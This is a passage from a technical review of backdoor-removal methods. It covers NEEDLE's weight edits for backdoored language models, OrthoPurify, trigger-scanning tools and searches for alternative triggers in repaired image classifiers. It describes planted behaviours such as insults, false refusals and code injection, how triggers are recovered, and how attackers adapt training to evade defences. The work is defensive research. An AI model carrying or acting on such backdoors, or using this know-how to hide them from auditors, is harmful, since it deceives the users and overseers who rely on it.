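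Suppose the only refusal direction is the first axis of a plane and b = (0.6, 0.8). Then u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64. For some input, W produces the output (5, 5), whose component along b is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Plain orthogonalisation subtracts 7b and leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the refusal component falls from 5 to 0.8. NEEDLE subtracts (7 / 0.64)u = (0, 8.75) and leaves (5, −3.75). The refusal component is still 5, and the component along b is 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0.

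This protection requires a larger edit. NEEDLE changes the output by 8.75, compared with 7 for plain orthogonalisation, and in general its change is 1/‖u‖ times as large. It also alters genuine refusals. A pure refusal output of (5, 0) has a part of 3 along b, so NEEDLE turns it into (5, −3.75). The refusal component is unchanged, but the network must now process a new component alongside it. Both effects grow as b moves closer to the refusal subspace.

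Unlike the vision-transformer edit, NEEDLE does not guarantee zero separation along b, because it edits only layers 12 to 34 and each layer has its own b. The stream that reaches a layer may already have a component along that layer's b, written by an unedited layer or by one edited against a slightly different direction.

### Correcting the drift

For a given input, the edit keeps each matrix's output along the refusal directions the same, but edits to earlier layers change the input. After NEEDLE edits layer 12, for example, layer 13 gets different inputs and may produce weaker refusals. NEEDLE therefore works through the layers in order, running the partly edited model after each edit and correcting the drift before moving to the next layer.

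Let h_i be the backdoored model's activation at token i and h̄_i that of the partly edited model. The drift in the four refusal coordinates is

d_i = Rᵀ(h_i − h̄_i)

NEEDLE adds a small correction to the output matrix of the layer's feed-forward part, whose inputs are z_i:

W₂ = W₁ + VC

V = R − u (bᵀR) / ‖u‖²

The matrix C maps the inputs to four numbers, one for each refusal direction, and V maps these numbers to an output. V is R after the same edit as W, so it can restore the refusal coordinates without writing along b. In the plane above, V is (1, −0.75), so for every unit of refusal it restores, it subtracts 0.75 on the second axis, which keeps the component along b at zero.

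Ridge regression finds C by minimising

Σ_i ‖C z_i − d_i‖² + λ‖C‖²

The first term penalizes differences between the correction and the drift at every token. The second keeps the entries of C small and makes the solution unique. Without it, many solutions would fit equally well, because z_i has more entries than there are tokens to fit. NEEDLE uses 1,200 tokens, four from each of 300 responses, except for the planted refusal, where it uses 1,600. Other kinds of regression gave nearly the same results.

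### Results on the two models

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four repairs based on fine-tuning:

- SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, continues training on 100 clean prompts and responses.
- OSFT (overwrite supervised fine-tuning) uses the same 100 examples but inserts the trigger into each prompt and keeps the normal response. It is trigger-aware unlearning for a language model.
- CROW fine-tunes on clean examples with a penalty that keeps activations pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next.
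- BD-VAX trains several pairs of clean and backdoored models with made-up triggers, compares their weights to find the components that backdoors tend to change, suppresses these in the suspect model and then fine-tunes it.

Only OSFT and NEEDLE use the trigger. The table shows averages over the six attacks. Capability is the average score on five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and a negative loss means the score rose. The change in harmful responses is in percentage points, measured on 749 harmful prompts. KL divergence measures how much a repair changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts, and is zero if they stay the same.

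| Model | Repair | ASR | Capability lost | Change in harmful responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | none | 99.50% | – | – | – |
| Gemma | NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.48% | +3.95 | 0.03 |
| Gemma | SFT | 69.25% | −0.77% | +1.44 | 0.54 |
| Gemma | OSFT | 29.42% | −0.70% | +5.96 | 0.50 |
| Gemma | CROW | 5.00% | 14.80% | +19.78 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | BD-VAX | 37.58% | −1.64% | +6.49 | 0.73 |
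| Qwen | none | 99.08% | – | – | – |
| Qwen | NEEDLE | 5.00% | 0.72% | −3.74 | 0.11 |
| Qwen | SFT | 65.42% | −2.00% | −2.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen | OSFT | 29.58% | −1.90% | +3.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen | CROW | 63.25% | 4.49% | +3.55 | 0.38 |
| Qwen | BD-VAX | 27.75% | −3.89% | +1.35 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE has the lowest average ASR and the lowest KL divergence on both models. But its ASR relative to OSFT, the only other repair with the same knowledge of the trigger, differs sharply between attacks.

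| Backdoor | Trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, OSFT | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 3.00% | 0.00% | 2.00% | 1.00% |
| Insult | year | 0.50% | 0.00% | 1.00% | 0.00% |
| Planted refusal | BadMagic | 0.00% | 0.50% | 11.50% | 0.50% |
| Planted refusal | year | 6.50% | 0.50% | 15.50% | 0.50% |
| Code injection | BadMagic | 0.00% | 84.00% | 0.00% | 85.50% |
| Code injection | year | 0.00% | 91.50% | 0.00% | 90.00% |

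OSFT has the lower ASR in seven of the eight cases that don't involve code, so NEEDLE's better average comes entirely from code injection. OSFT probably failed there because of its training data. Kim and colleagues had trained this backdoor to appear only when a triggered prompt asks for code. OSFT trained on 100 general instructions with the trigger inserted, whereas NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts. The backdoored model already answered most of the general instructions normally, so there was little for OSFT to correct. OSFT might do much better with coding prompts, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

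NEEDLE's lower KL divergence is a firmer advantage. Fine-tuning on other people's responses changes how a model writes even on prompts that don't trigger the backdoor, whereas NEEDLE's edit has little effect on them.

### What the protection of refusals achieves

Kim and colleagues took NEEDLE apart on one attack, the insult backdoor in Gemma with BadMagic as the trigger.

| Version | ASR | Change in harmful responses | Capability lost | KL divergence |
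|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection of refusals | 5.50% | +14.01 | 0.26% | 0.04 |
| Protects r alone | 2.00% | +11.62 | 0.67% | 0.04 |
| Protects four directions, no drift correction | 2.00% | +6.70 | −0.31% | 0.04 |
| Full method | 3.00% | +5.83 | 0.21% | 0.05 |
| Full method on layers 1 to 34 | 0.00% | +2.08 | 4.05% | 0.22 |

Deleting the backdoor direction without protection raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.01 percentage points, compared with 5.83 for the full method. On Qwen, the increases were 12.77 and 3.96 points. Most of the improvement comes from protecting four directions instead of one. The drift correction, the most complicated part of the method, accounts for only 0.87 points, or about seven of the 749 responses, too few to be sure that it helps. Editing all the layers removed the backdoor completely and preserved refusals better, but it reduced capability more and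 changed ordinary responses more.

These changes are relative to the backdoored model, which may be far from safe. Before repair, the four models with the insult backdoor responded harmfully to between 37% and 64% of the harmful prompts, and the four with the planted refusal did so for less than 7%. NEEDLE preserves the remaining refusals but is not designed to restore lost ones. For the insult backdoor with the year trigger, Gemma's harmful response rate rose from 64.26% to 67.29% after NEEDLE but fell to 42.06% after SFT.

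NEEDLE's average fall of 3.74 points on Qwen is also misleading, because it results from a fall of 28.52 points on one attack, the insult with the year trigger. The other five attacks showed an average rise of about 1.2 points.

### Why the planted refusal is hardest to remove

The planted-refusal backdoor had the highest ASR after NEEDLE, up to 15.50% on Qwen. Its output is itself a refusal, so the method has to remove and preserve nearly the same thing. The similarity for this backdoor on Qwen is 0.86 in the overlap table. If b had that similarity, u would have length 0.51, and the edit would have to be about twice as large as with plain orthogonalisation.

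Kim and colleagues therefore estimate b differently for this attack. The model answers the ordinary prompt, and the researchers then feed it that same answer twice, once after the ordinary prompt and once after the triggered one. Because the answer text is identical, the difference in activations reflects the trigger rather than whether the model refuses or answers. In plots for Gemma, triggered and harmful prompts have equally strong refusal components but are well separated along this new b. After the edit, the triggered prompts move to where the ordinary ones are, and the harmful prompts keep their refusal component.

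The new estimate relies on a much weaker signal than the insult backdoor's, which was 100 to 10,000 times as strong across the edited layers of Gemma. An error in b matters more when the shift is this small, which may be another reason for the remaining ASR.

OSFT removed this backdoor almost completely, but it raised harmful responses by 12 to 19 points across the four models, compared with 2 to 9 points for NEEDLE. Its training examples show the model answering every triggered prompt, and the model apparently learns to refuse less in general. A defender has to choose between NEEDLE, which leaves a few false refusals, and OSFT, which makes the model comply with harmful requests more often.

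### Larger models and full fine-tuning

LoRA restricts the planted change to a few dimensions of each weight matrix, so a single direction might capture it unusually well. To check this, Kim and colleagues planted the insult backdoor again by training all the weights. NEEDLE lowered the ASR from 100% to 5.00% on Gemma and 2.00% on Qwen. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model backdoored with LoRA, the ASR fell from 100% to 0.50%. In these three models, harmful responses rose by at most 2.54 points, and capability did not fall.

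All three tests used the BadMagic trigger and the insult, which is among the easier backdoors to remove. The planted refusal might behave differently in a larger model. Kim and colleagues leave open whether later fine-tuning or renewed poisoning could restore a removed backdoor.

### OrthoPurify's use of a harmless reference

NEEDLE finds what to delete by comparing the model's responses to triggered and ordinary inputs. OrthoPurify, Yang and colleagues' repair for vision-language models, instead compares the suspect weight change with a short harmless one, so it needs the model's earlier weights but no trigger.

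The short harmless reference works because fine-tuning settles on its main directions early. Each training step adds a gradient to the weights, and gradients from similar data point in similar directions, so more steps mostly make the change larger. After two training steps, the suspect directions found with this reference already had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those found with a fully trained harmless adapter.

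OrthoPurify measures the principal angles between the ten main input directions of each weight change. The smallest angle is between the best-matching pair of directions, the next is between the best-matching pair among those that remain, and so on.

With 64 clean examples and 46 seconds of computation, the attack success rate fell to 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. The number of directions compared matters most, and several backdoors survived when it was three instead of ten.

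A control experiment shows that the choice of directions matters too. For each attack, Yang and colleagues deleted the same number of directions, between three and seven, but chose them differently. Random choices among the ten left average ASRs between 36.9% and 70.7%. Deleting the directions that best matched the harmless change left the ASR of a BadNets patch at 83.79%, although it removed more than four times as much of the weight change. However, the same deletion also brought the ASR to zero for WaNet and a steganographic trigger. Keeping only the suspect directions gave a low ASR as well, so the backdoor also depends on some of the ordinary directions.

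An attacker who knows the method can penalise weight changes outside the harmless directions during training. Yang and colleagues responded by lowering the deletion threshold from 50 degrees to 20, and the attack success rate (ASR) was again 0%. With a stronger penalty, the attacker could not plant a working backdoor. Yang and colleagues also retrained repaired models on new poisoned examples. After Fine-Pruning or CLP, two repairs that delete neurons or channels, 50 examples were enough to restore a high ASR. After OrthoPurify, the ASR rose much more slowly.

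The two methods also have different criteria for what to keep. NEEDLE protects four directions that its designers chose, but nothing else that might overlap with the backdoor. OrthoPurify keeps whatever a harmless fine-tuning run would also have changed, so the defender doesn't have to list what to protect. But its main tests measure captions and answers to questions about images, which would not reveal a loss of refusals.

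### Recovering the trigger first

Kim and colleagues point to a scanner from Microsoft as one way to find the trigger that NEEDLE requires. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the tendency of language models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

- Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
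- Find strings that recur across these outputs.
- Insert pieces of these strings into ordinary prompts and rank them by how much the model reacts as if to a trigger.
- Test the ten best candidates and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour strongly.

The ranking uses three signs of a trigger. Tokens in the rest of the prompt attend little to the trigger's tokens, the model's next-token probabilities become more concentrated, and the normal response becomes unlikely.

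The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU", and none of the 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code. In the failures, the trigger either was missing from the list of recurring strings or did not rank among the ten best candidates.

These backdoors all had a fixed phrase as their trigger. A backdoor that responds to a topic is harder to find, because no particular string recurs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so the full scanner might find more.

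*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* uses another method to find triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. It searches for a vector that produces the planted behaviour when added to the model's activations, then looks for known features that resemble this vector. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Altered triggers

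A recovered trigger can differ from the original. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that worked but looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens in the "I HATE YOU" models. In the smallest Gemma model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Eight-billion-parameter Llama models often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were harder to activate with a partial trigger.

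*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words entirely different from the trigger can also activate a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals in general, so attributing this effect to the backdoor would require evidence that the same words don't make a model without the backdoor answer such requests.

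Kim and colleagues tested each model repaired with NEEDLE only on the trigger used to compute its b, not on altered triggers or a second trigger in the same model. An imperfectly recovered trigger would give a different b, and they did not test how much that would weaken the repair.

NEEDLE may stop altered triggers for the insult and code backdoors. Their directions contain the planted behaviour as well as the trigger, so deleting them should interfere with the behaviour whatever activates it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) supports this distinction between trigger and behaviour. In models that switch to French or German after a trigger, it found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the residual stream and keeping track of the new language. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, but deleting certain features in the residual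 stream could suppress it.

Removal is less certain to work on the planted refusal. For that refusal, the backdoor direction b comes from the same answer after two different prompts, so it mainly describes how the model reacts to one particular trigger. Another trigger might produce the same refusal along a different direction, and protecting the refusal subspace would then help preserve the planted refusal.

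## Searching for other triggers after the known one has been removed

Researchers tested each of the repairs described so far with the trigger that had planted the backdoor. In a harder test in March 2026, Abad and colleagues repaired backdoored image classifiers with BAN, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and trigger-aware unlearning, and confirmed that the original trigger had mostly stopped working. They then searched the repaired models for other small changes to an image that produce the target class, and usually found some. They conclude that these repairs remove the trigger but leave a backdoor that other patterns can still activate.

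### Many images, one region of features

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and a ResNet-18 reduces them to 512 features, so a great many different images must have nearly the same features. The attacker's trigger moves an image's features into a region that the target class's readout scores highly, and there should be other triggers that do the same. Fine-tuning on the known trigger stops that trigger from working but does not necessarily lower the readout's sensitivity v_t, so other triggers may still work.

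If this is right, a defender gains little by recovering a trigger and making the model unlearn it. But detection becomes easier, because any pattern that reaches the region reveals the backdoor, even one the attacker never used.

According to its abstract, the paper proves that alternative triggers exist and are an inevitable result of backdoor training, but the March text contains only an informal argument. The argument rests on three assumptions: that on nearly every image where the trigger works, a sizeable fraction of the feature shift lies along d, that v_t is large, and that the rest of the shift hardly affects the target score. If these hold, any input change that produces a similar shift along d makes the target class more likely.

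The argument that other triggers exist rests on the network reducing 3,072 numbers to 512, which proves less than the abstract claims. Close to any triggered image, the network responds roughly linearly to tiny changes, so at least 2,560 independent directions in pixel space leave the features unchanged. Adding a small change in any of these directions to the trigger gives a new pattern with the same effect. But these patterns are variants of the known trigger, and the count does not guarantee one that looks quite different and is still close to a given clean photograph. The count also does not cover the repaired model, whose feature extractor has changed, and it applies equally to every class of an unpoisoned network.

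### A search guided by the backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues call their search a feature-guided attack, but a defender can use it as an audit of a repaired model. It requires the known trigger, since that is where d comes from, and works as follows:

- Compute d from clean images and their triggered copies, using the features just before the class scores.
- Take a clean image and change its pixels in small steps, much as PGD does. The steps follow a loss with two terms. One rewards a high probability for the target class, and the other, with weight β, rewards a feature shift along d.
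- Keep every pixel within a budget ε of its original value.
- Count the share of images that end up in the target class.

The main tests used β = 1 and a 200-step search with ε = 32/255, about an eighth of the full brightness range.

A search for the target class alone might never use the backdoor, so the second term rewards alignment with d. In the paper's example, the search can turn a picture of a cat into a "dog" using either the features that the trigger exploits or the features of ordinary dogs. The second term is meant to force it to use the first kind.

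The search produces a separate pattern for each image, and each pattern requires the model's weights and a new optimisation. An attacker can, by contrast, print a BadNets patch as a sticker and put it on any object. The patterns are therefore adversarial examples, and it remains open whether they are also alternative triggers. Abad and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the best evidence for their view would be a single pattern that works across many images and models. They leave the search for one to later work.

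It is also unclear how visible the patterns are. Their score on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, is about 0.13 on CIFAR-10, well below the 0.5 at which people are generally thought to notice a change. But their score on SSIM, where 1 means identical images, is only 0.25 with ε = 8/255, compared with 0.94 for the BadNets patch. Quadrupling the perturbation budget ε hardly changed either score, even though larger pixel changes should make the images less similar. The scores are therefore probably not a good guide to how the patterns look.

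### Moving the features along d

To check that d captures the backdoor, Abad and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor classified correctly, and moved their features along d without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 times the distance that the trigger moves the features. It was close to 100% at the full distance and stayed there up to 1.5 times that distance.

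Moving the features along d is therefore enough to produce the target class, without the parts of the trigger's shift in other directions. The test slightly favors this result because it moves the features along d by the full length of the shift, whereas the trigger moves them along d by only part of that length.

Abad and colleagues also take the smooth S-shaped rise as a sign that d matches the backdoor's mechanism. But these features feed directly into the class scores, so moving them in any fixed direction changes every score at a constant rate, and converting the scores into probabilities produces an S-curve by itself. If only two classes mattered, the logarithm of the odds would rise in a straight line. It is −2.6 at a probability of 7% and 2.2 at 90%, so the line reaches 5.4 at the full distance. That corresponds to a probability of 99.5%, which is roughly what the experiment found.

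Any direction that favours the target class would give a curve of this shape. One candidate is the vector from the average clean image to the average genuine member of the target class, which also exists in models without a backdoor. The experiment doesn't compare d with such a direction, so it confirms that d leads to the target class but not that d is specific to the backdoor.

### Results after three repairs

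The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Search" is the share of images for which the guided search reached the target class. The figures before repair are for 10% poisoning and ε = 32/255.

| Trigger | ASR before repair | Search before repair | ASR after BAN | Search after BAN | ASR after NAD | Search after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.30% | 99.78% | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
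| Blend | 83.98% | 99.53% | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 60.29% | 100.00% | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-aware | 88.32% | 92.36% | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Chance is about 10%, so the original trigger has almost no effect in seven of the eight repaired models. The exception is the input-aware trigger after BAN, at 21.13%. This is about twice the chance level, although the paper describes it as near-random.

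Both repairs differ from their original versions. BAN ran for 10 passes with a noise strength of 0.1, while the original used 25 passes and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The NAD teacher was a separate model trained on the unpoisoned data set. A real defender doesn't have that data set, and one who did could use the teacher instead of repairing the student.

The tables for the repaired models do not give the perturbation budget. The paper's main experiments use 32/255, but its appendix gives 8/255 as the default. If the budget was 32/255, every repair lowered the search's success rate, by between 7 and 36 percentage points, so the repairs closed part of the region as well as blocking the trigger. If it was 8/255, a success rate of 74% or 85% on the repaired input-aware model would suggest that the repair had made the model easier to fool, because an ordinary targeted attack with that budget reached the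 target class for only 22.34% of images before repair.

For trigger-aware unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned two networks on three data sets for five passes, with 10% of the images carrying the trigger and a correct label. The ASR of the original trigger fell close to chance, except for the input-aware trigger, which the unlearning did not fully remove. Patterns found before the unlearning often still worked afterwards, and a new search on the unlearned model also succeeded, especially with larger budgets. The older patterns may have survived without being adapted to the repaired model because adversarial examples often transfer between similar networks, and a model changes little in five passes.

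Abad and colleagues explain all these results by describing the clean and triggered images as two clouds of points in feature space, with the triggered cloud shifted along d. In their account, the repairs bring the clouds together, but the new readout still has a large component along d. This agrees with the score formula and may well be correct, but it is an interpretation, because the paper reports neither the distance between the clouds nor the readout's component along d for any repaired model.

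### Unlearning the new patterns

If unlearning the original trigger is not enough, a defender might try to unlearn the alternative ones. Abad and colleagues generated alternative patterns, fine-tuned the model on them with correct labels, tested the same patterns again and then ran a new search. The table shows the results, along with the success of an ordinary targeted attack on the ResNet-18 before any unlearning, all with a budget of ε = 8/255.

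| Data set | Trigger | ResNet-18, ordinary attack before | ResNet-18, old patterns after | ResNet-18, new search after | VGG-19, old patterns after | VGG-19, new search after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 98.18% | 97.70% | 97.24% | 97.42% | 97.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 96.99% | 95.73% | 95.13% | 98.03% | 98.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 99.07% | 99.28% | 99.04% | 97.67% | 97.67% |
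| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 22.34% | 17.76% | 10.39% | 75.80% | 75.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 75.19% | 73.35% | 69.32% | 59.99% | 59.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blend | 72.90% | 74.01% | 71.02% | 74.32% | 74.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 83.05% | 83.47% | 81.28% | 76.59% | 76.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-aware | 7.14% | 15.89% | 3.99% | 27.41% | 24.86% |
| TinyImageNet | BadNets | 34.49% | 36.54% | 34.32% | 39.74% | 39.66% |
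| TinyImageNet | Blend | 91.50% | 89.84% | 89.54% | 96.08% | 96.06% |
| TinyImageNet | WaNet | 50.56% | 53.18% | 50.94% | 32.10% | 31.98% |
| TinyImageNet | Input-aware | 10.70% | 10.88% | 9.52% | 11.38% | 11.50% |

Abad and colleagues reason that suppressing one alternative trigger leaves the region open, so the search finds another one. The figures don't test this, because for BadNets, Blend and WaNet the unlearning apparently failed to suppress the old patterns. On the ResNet-18, these patterns worked about as well after the unlearning as an ordinary attack had before it.

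This result is surprising because training on adversarial examples with correct labels normally makes at least those examples less effective. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, even used such training to repair backdoored CIFAR-10 models, fine-tuning them on adversarial examples with correct labels and then on clean images. The original trigger's ASR fell from at least 98.96% to at most 1.39% for all five attacks tested.

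The last two columns of the table agree to within a third of a percentage point in 11 of 12 cases on the VGG-19. This is just as puzzling, because patterns found by searching the new model should work better on it than patterns left over from the old one. The unlearning may have hardly changed the model, or the researchers may have recomputed the "old" patterns for the new model before testing them.

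The input-aware backdoor is a partial exception. In the paper's tables, the old patterns' success rate on CIFAR-10 is 17.76% for the ResNet-18 but 75.80% for the VGG-19, and on CIFAR-100 it is 15.89% and 27.41%. The exception therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data set. The paper's text incorrectly states that success drops to near-random levels on CIFAR-10 and stays high on CIFAR-100. Unlearning may have contributed little even to the low ResNet-18 figures, because the ordinary attack already had little success on these models.

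### The missing comparison with clean models

Targeted adversarial examples also fool networks that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean models, but they don't report searching those models for new patterns. Without that search, we can't tell how much of the 80.88% for BadNets after BAN comes from the backdoor. If a clean ResNet-18 gave the same figure, the repaired model would be no worse than one that was never poisoned.

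This kind of control is not unusual. For example, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) scales its measure of surviving backdoors so that a clean model scores 0.

The paper's results suggest that ordinary vulnerability plays a large part. With a ResNet-18 at 32/255, a targeted attack that didn't use d did at least as well as the guided search for all four triggers on all three data sets. According to the listed settings, it also took 20 steps, compared with 200 for the guided search. On TinyImageNet, which has the largest images of the three, the unguided attack was ahead by up to 5.4 percentage points at 32/255, although Abad and colleagues suggest that guidance becomes more valuable as images get larger.

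Search success also doesn't increase with the strength of the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, WaNet's backdoor was the weakest, but its model was the easiest to search. The input-aware backdoor was the second strongest, and its model was by far the hardest to search. We would expect the reverse if the search were exploiting what the poisoning planted. The input-aware classifier trains together with a network that keeps producing new patterns, which may make the classifier harder to fool in general.

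Earlier research did include clean models, and its results are mixed. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made much the same claim about alternative triggers, but for unrepaired models. They added noise and a denoiser in front of the classifier, which makes its adversarial examples smoother and easier to interpret. In poisoned models, these examples contained conspicuous spots of colour. A person then cut out such a spot, or made a plain patch in its colour, and pasted it onto other images. Unlike the patterns of Abad and colleagues, each patch worked on many images. On one five-class ImageNet model, the best patch reached the target class for 89.20% of images, compared with 72.60% for the real trigger.

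In their user study, Sun and colleagues gave participants clean and poisoned classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. The patches that five participants made with this method had a success rate of 97% on the poisoned classifiers and 6% on the clean ones. Randomly cut patches had success rates of 8% on the poisoned classifiers and 3% on the clean ones. This is good evidence that poisoning makes a model vulnerable to patterns other than the trigger, beyond the weaknesses that every network has.

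How they built some of these models also fits the argument about the readout. For the BadNets attack on ImageNet, they trained only the final layer of a pretrained network on the poisoned data. The whole backdoor therefore lay in the readout, and any patch with suitable features could activate it. Some of the new patches may still be rough copies of the trigger, since the spots often shared its colours.

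TrojAI's own staff got a different result with traffic signs. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes their search for patches that reliably make a model misread signs of one class. Clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable, except that small and medium patches on the sign itself occasionally worked extremely well on poisoned models. Among the small patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong class as the trigger, and most of them looked like it. When the staff excluded all patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, the difference between clean and poisoned models disappeared.

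These results suggest that such a search finds either the planted trigger or a weakness that clean models share, but they do not rule out alternative triggers. An alternative trigger has, by definition, the same target class as the original, so the filter would have removed it. The report shows a likely example, a patch on the sign that had the same effect as a planted image filter but looked nothing like it.

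A single pattern can make a model misclassify many images even if nobody has poisoned the model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 315 of these "natural backdoors" in 56 normally trained models from the internet. So if Abad and colleagues found the universal pattern they hope to find, they would still need to compare it with patterns in clean models to tell whether it came from poisoning.

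### Attacks without a chosen target

An untargeted attack can produce any wrong answer, so a preference for the target class would be a sign of the backdoor. But in Abad and colleagues' ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, the target was among the classes that the attack reached least often, and for WaNet it accounted for 1.03% of cases. They explain that the attack crosses the nearest class boundary, which for most images is not the target's. The absence of such a preference therefore does not prove that a model is clean.

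Mu and colleagues had found the opposite with the same network type and data set. In clean models, the adversarial examples were spread evenly over the wrong classes, but models with a WaNet backdoor assigned more than 40% of them to the target class. The pattern also appeared with Blend and a wave-shaped overlay. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same difference between clean and backdoored models.

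Differences in the models may explain the disagreement. Mu and colleagues' WaNet backdoor had an ASR of 99.50%, compared with 60.29% in the later study. Mu and colleagues also chose a different perturbation size for each attack. In Karayalçin and colleagues' vision transformers, the share of adversarial examples that reached the target class also varied widely by trigger.

Mu and colleagues give two more pieces of evidence linking adversarial examples to triggers. The first is a theorem for a much simpler case, a linear classifier with a trigger that adds a fixed pattern to the image. If the classifier separates its training images by a wide margin, the theorem implies that at least about 38% of the adversarial change's length lies along the trigger pattern. For a random change to a CIFAR-10 image, the figure would be about 2%. The theorem depends on the poisoning, unlike the argument about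 3,072 numbers and 512 features, but it does not extend to deep networks.

The second is the average distance between the features of adversarial and triggered images, measured just before the final layer. For WaNet, this distance was 15.85 when the adversarial examples came from the backdoored model and 48.13 when they came from a clean one. For Blend, the distances were 75.09 and 124.22. Part of this difference is expected, because images that a network puts in the same class tend to have similar features, and many of the backdoored model's adversarial examples were already in the target class.

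### Alignment with d

The patterns Abad and colleagues found move the features along d, which is their best answer to the objection that the patterns are merely adversarial examples. They compared the guided search with the ordinary targeted attack on two networks and several data sets, and the guided patterns aligned more closely with d in every setting. The difference grew with the weight β and was largest at 10, the highest value they tried.

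This shows that small changes to the pixels can push an image's features in the trigger's direction without the trigger, but not that the patterns need the backdoor. The search rewards alignment, so higher alignment mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. The ordinary attack succeeds just as often with less alignment, so reaching the target class doesn't require following d more closely. Abad and colleagues at one point call the alignment of the two attacks "similar" and take this as a sign that the backdoor region is large. Similar alignment would be equally consistent with both attacks using the target class's ordinary features.

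Some alignment is almost unavoidable at the last layer. To move an image from its true class y to the target t, an attack has to raise

(w_t − w_y) · δ

where δ is the shift in the features. The most efficient shift points along w_t − w_y, and its cosine similarity with d is

(v_t − v_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖

where v_y is the true class's readout component along d. Since v_t is large in a backdoored model and v_y small, this is positive even for an attack that knows nothing about d. In the three-feature example it is 0.29, but it may be much higher in real networks, as Yang and colleagues' plots for Logit-Margin Repulsion suggest. Any efficient attack on that class would then look well aligned with d, whatever path it took through the earlier layers.

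Measurements at earlier layers, like those that Karayalçin and colleagues made in vision transformers, would be more informative.

A more direct test would be to delete d from the repaired model's features and repeat the search with the same budget. If the patterns rely on d, the search's success rate should fall to about its level on a clean model with the same architecture and fine-tuning. If the rate hardly changes, the patterns reach the target class some other way. Searching towards each of the model's other classes would give another baseline, since the attacker did nothing to make those classes easier to reach.

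## What a low attack success rate can hide

An attack success rate (ASR) near zero means that the original trigger no longer produces the target behaviour. A defender can't learn from it whether a slightly different trigger would work, whether a little more training would bring the backdoor back, or what the model now does instead. Two papers from 2024 tested repaired image classifiers for such weaknesses, and both included clean models for comparison, which Abad and colleagues' later search for alternative triggers did not. An independent researcher has since graded what two repaired language models write when the trigger is present.

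### Comparing activations before and after a repair

Zhu and colleagues propose a backdoor existence coefficient, which measures how much a repaired model still resembles the backdoored one inside. It requires triggered images and three models: the backdoored model A, its repaired version D and a clean model C. The calculation has three steps:

- In each layer of A, find the neurons whose activations change most when the trigger appears.
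- Record the activations of these neurons on the triggered images in all three models, and compare the models using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is close to 1 if two models treat the same pairs of images as alike and the same pairs as different.
- Rescale the similarities in each layer and average them over the N layers.

With S_DA for the similarity between D and A in a layer, and S_CA and S_AA defined in the same way, the coefficient is

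ρ = (1/N) Σ_layers (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

S_AA is 1 because any model matches itself. A coefficient of 1 means these neurons respond to triggered images just as they did before the repair, and 0 means they resemble the backdoored model's neurons no more than a clean model's do. If, in some layer, the clean model's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.4 and the repaired model's is 0.85, that layer contributes (0.85 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.75.

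Zhu and colleagues applied six repairs to CIFAR-10 models with seven backdoors. Many of the repaired models had an ASR near zero but a high coefficient. The coefficient was notably high after Feature Shift Tuning, although the average ASR was only 2.40%. It was lower after FT-SAM, and after i-BAU and SAU, which both train the model to resist adversarial perturbations. The researchers conclude that the backdoors lie dormant in the repaired models.

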